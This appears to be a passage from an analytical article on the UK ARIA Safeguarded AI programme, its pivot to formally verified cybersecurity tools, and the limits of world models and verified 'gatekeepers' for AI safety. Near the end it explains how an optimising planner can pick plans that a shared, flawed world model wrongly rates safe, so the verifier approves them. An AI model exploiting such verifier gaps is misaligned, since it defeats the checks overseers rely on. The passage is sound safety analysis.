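The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in business- and safety-critical settings, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

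In November 2025, ARIA announced that it was abandoning its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team. It moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later made cybersecurity its priority and dropped a planned call for projects on controlling physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

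Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives two reasons for the changes: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA adds that the faster progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme needed to have an impact sooner and that feedback is much faster in information technology.

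None of these reasons is that models of physical systems had proved inadequate, so the change does not confirm Dickson's critique. But it moves the work to a field where the gap between model and reality is smaller, because a program is already a precise set of instructions. An earlier US defence programme tested formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Some gap remains, however. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

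The programme's tools are meant to cover more kinds of system than before, and Ammann still hopes to apply them to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. For scientific models, such as climate or epidemic models, the goal may have to shift from correctness to consistency, according to the thesis. Consistency is a more realistic goal, but it is not evidence of accuracy, since even the inaccurate rigid-clamp model is perfectly consistent.

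### Where the methods transfer best

Simulation practice offers the most support for guarantees about bounded physical systems. Ammann likewise says that the approach suits fields that are well understood scientifically and have little chaotic behaviour, such as managing electricity grids. The physics of a grid is well known, and operators can define which states are safe, measure voltages and currents, and compare them with a model's predictions. Predicting a rare chain of failures would still require extrapolation, so the guarantee would need to state the conditions in which it holds.

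Supply chains, another of Ammann's examples, are harder because they depend on people. Ammann expects individual differences to average out in large groups. They do when people act independently, but if everyone rushes to buy the same medicine after a news report, their actions add up.

### Where they transfer worst

People also change their behaviour in response to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, that record may no longer apply.

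Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could set conservative limits on human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation if an AI sends them fewer than some number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows the right number. It is hard to see how experiments could establish it safely.

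Unlike a bracket, an AI system that searches for the best plan can find gaps in the engineer's analysis, even if nobody intends it to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose a world model wrongly rates one plan in 10,000 as both safe and extremely good. A planner that picks one plan at random has a 0.01% chance of choosing such a plan. If it compares 10,000 independent plans and picks the one with the best predicted result, the chance is 63%. The verifier uses the same faulty model, so it would approve the plan. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will be wrong about the plans a powerful planner chooses.

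Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse delivery robot that was trained mainly in one corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the system keep updating its estimates of where the model is reliable, much like an engineer's validation domain, and treat such a route as uncertified until it has enough data. This would prevent the mistake if the system recognised that the shortcut was unfamiliar, but current estimates of a model's reliability often assume that the robot will keep visiting the same places.

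Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But guaranteeing safety is harder than carrying out such a plan, because a guarantee has to hold for every plan the verifier might approve, while a dangerous AI needs accurate predictions only for the plan it carries out.

Their other, stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit world model at least lets other people examine them. Engineers ask modellers to record their assumptions for the same reason. They also ask for measurements, because experts can examine an assumption carefully and still be wrong, as NASA's engineers were about the foam that hit Columbia.
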